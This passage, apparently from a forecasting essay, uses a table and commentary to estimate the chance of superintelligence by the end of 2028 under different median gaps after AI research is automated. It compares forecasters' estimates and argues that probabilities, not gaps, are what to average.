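| 6 months | 75% | 45% | 32% |
| 1 year | 50% | 30% | 21% |
| 2 years | 29% | 18% | 12% |
| 5 years | 13% | 8% | 5% |
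| 10 years | 7% | 4% | 3% |
| 24 years | 3% | 2% | 1% |

All six forecasters agree about automated research, but their estimates of the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2028 range from 2% to 45% before accounting for any slowdown. Surveyed AI researchers' answers imply a wait of roughly 24 years between high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and superintelligence, though HLMI is a more demanding starting point than a superhuman AI researcher.

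These figures are somewhat low for short gaps, because a superhuman AI researcher might arrive well before the end of 2027. If it arrived in mid-2027 and the median gap was one year, the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2028 would be 39% instead of 30%. The figures are probably too high for long gaps. A forecaster who expects a ten-year gap usually expects obstacles that take years to overcome, and so would give superintelligence less than a 7% chance of arriving in the first year.

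Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts use the same deadline, but for AI that surpasses every human expert, not necessarily by a wide margin. If both accepted the 60% figure, Kokotajlo's chance of more than 50% would imply a median gap of less than five months between the automation of AI research and such AI, and Erdil's 20% would imply about 20 months. They probably also disagree about when AI research will be automated, but a difference of little more than a year in the gap would be enough to explain their different forecasts.

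A forecaster unsure how long the gap between automated AI research and superintelligence will be should average the probabilities that different gaps imply, rather than the gaps themselves. A one-year median gap implies a 30% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2028, and a ten-year median implies 4%. A forecaster who thinks the two medians equally plausible should therefore put the chance at 17%. Using the average gap of five and a half years would give only 7%.
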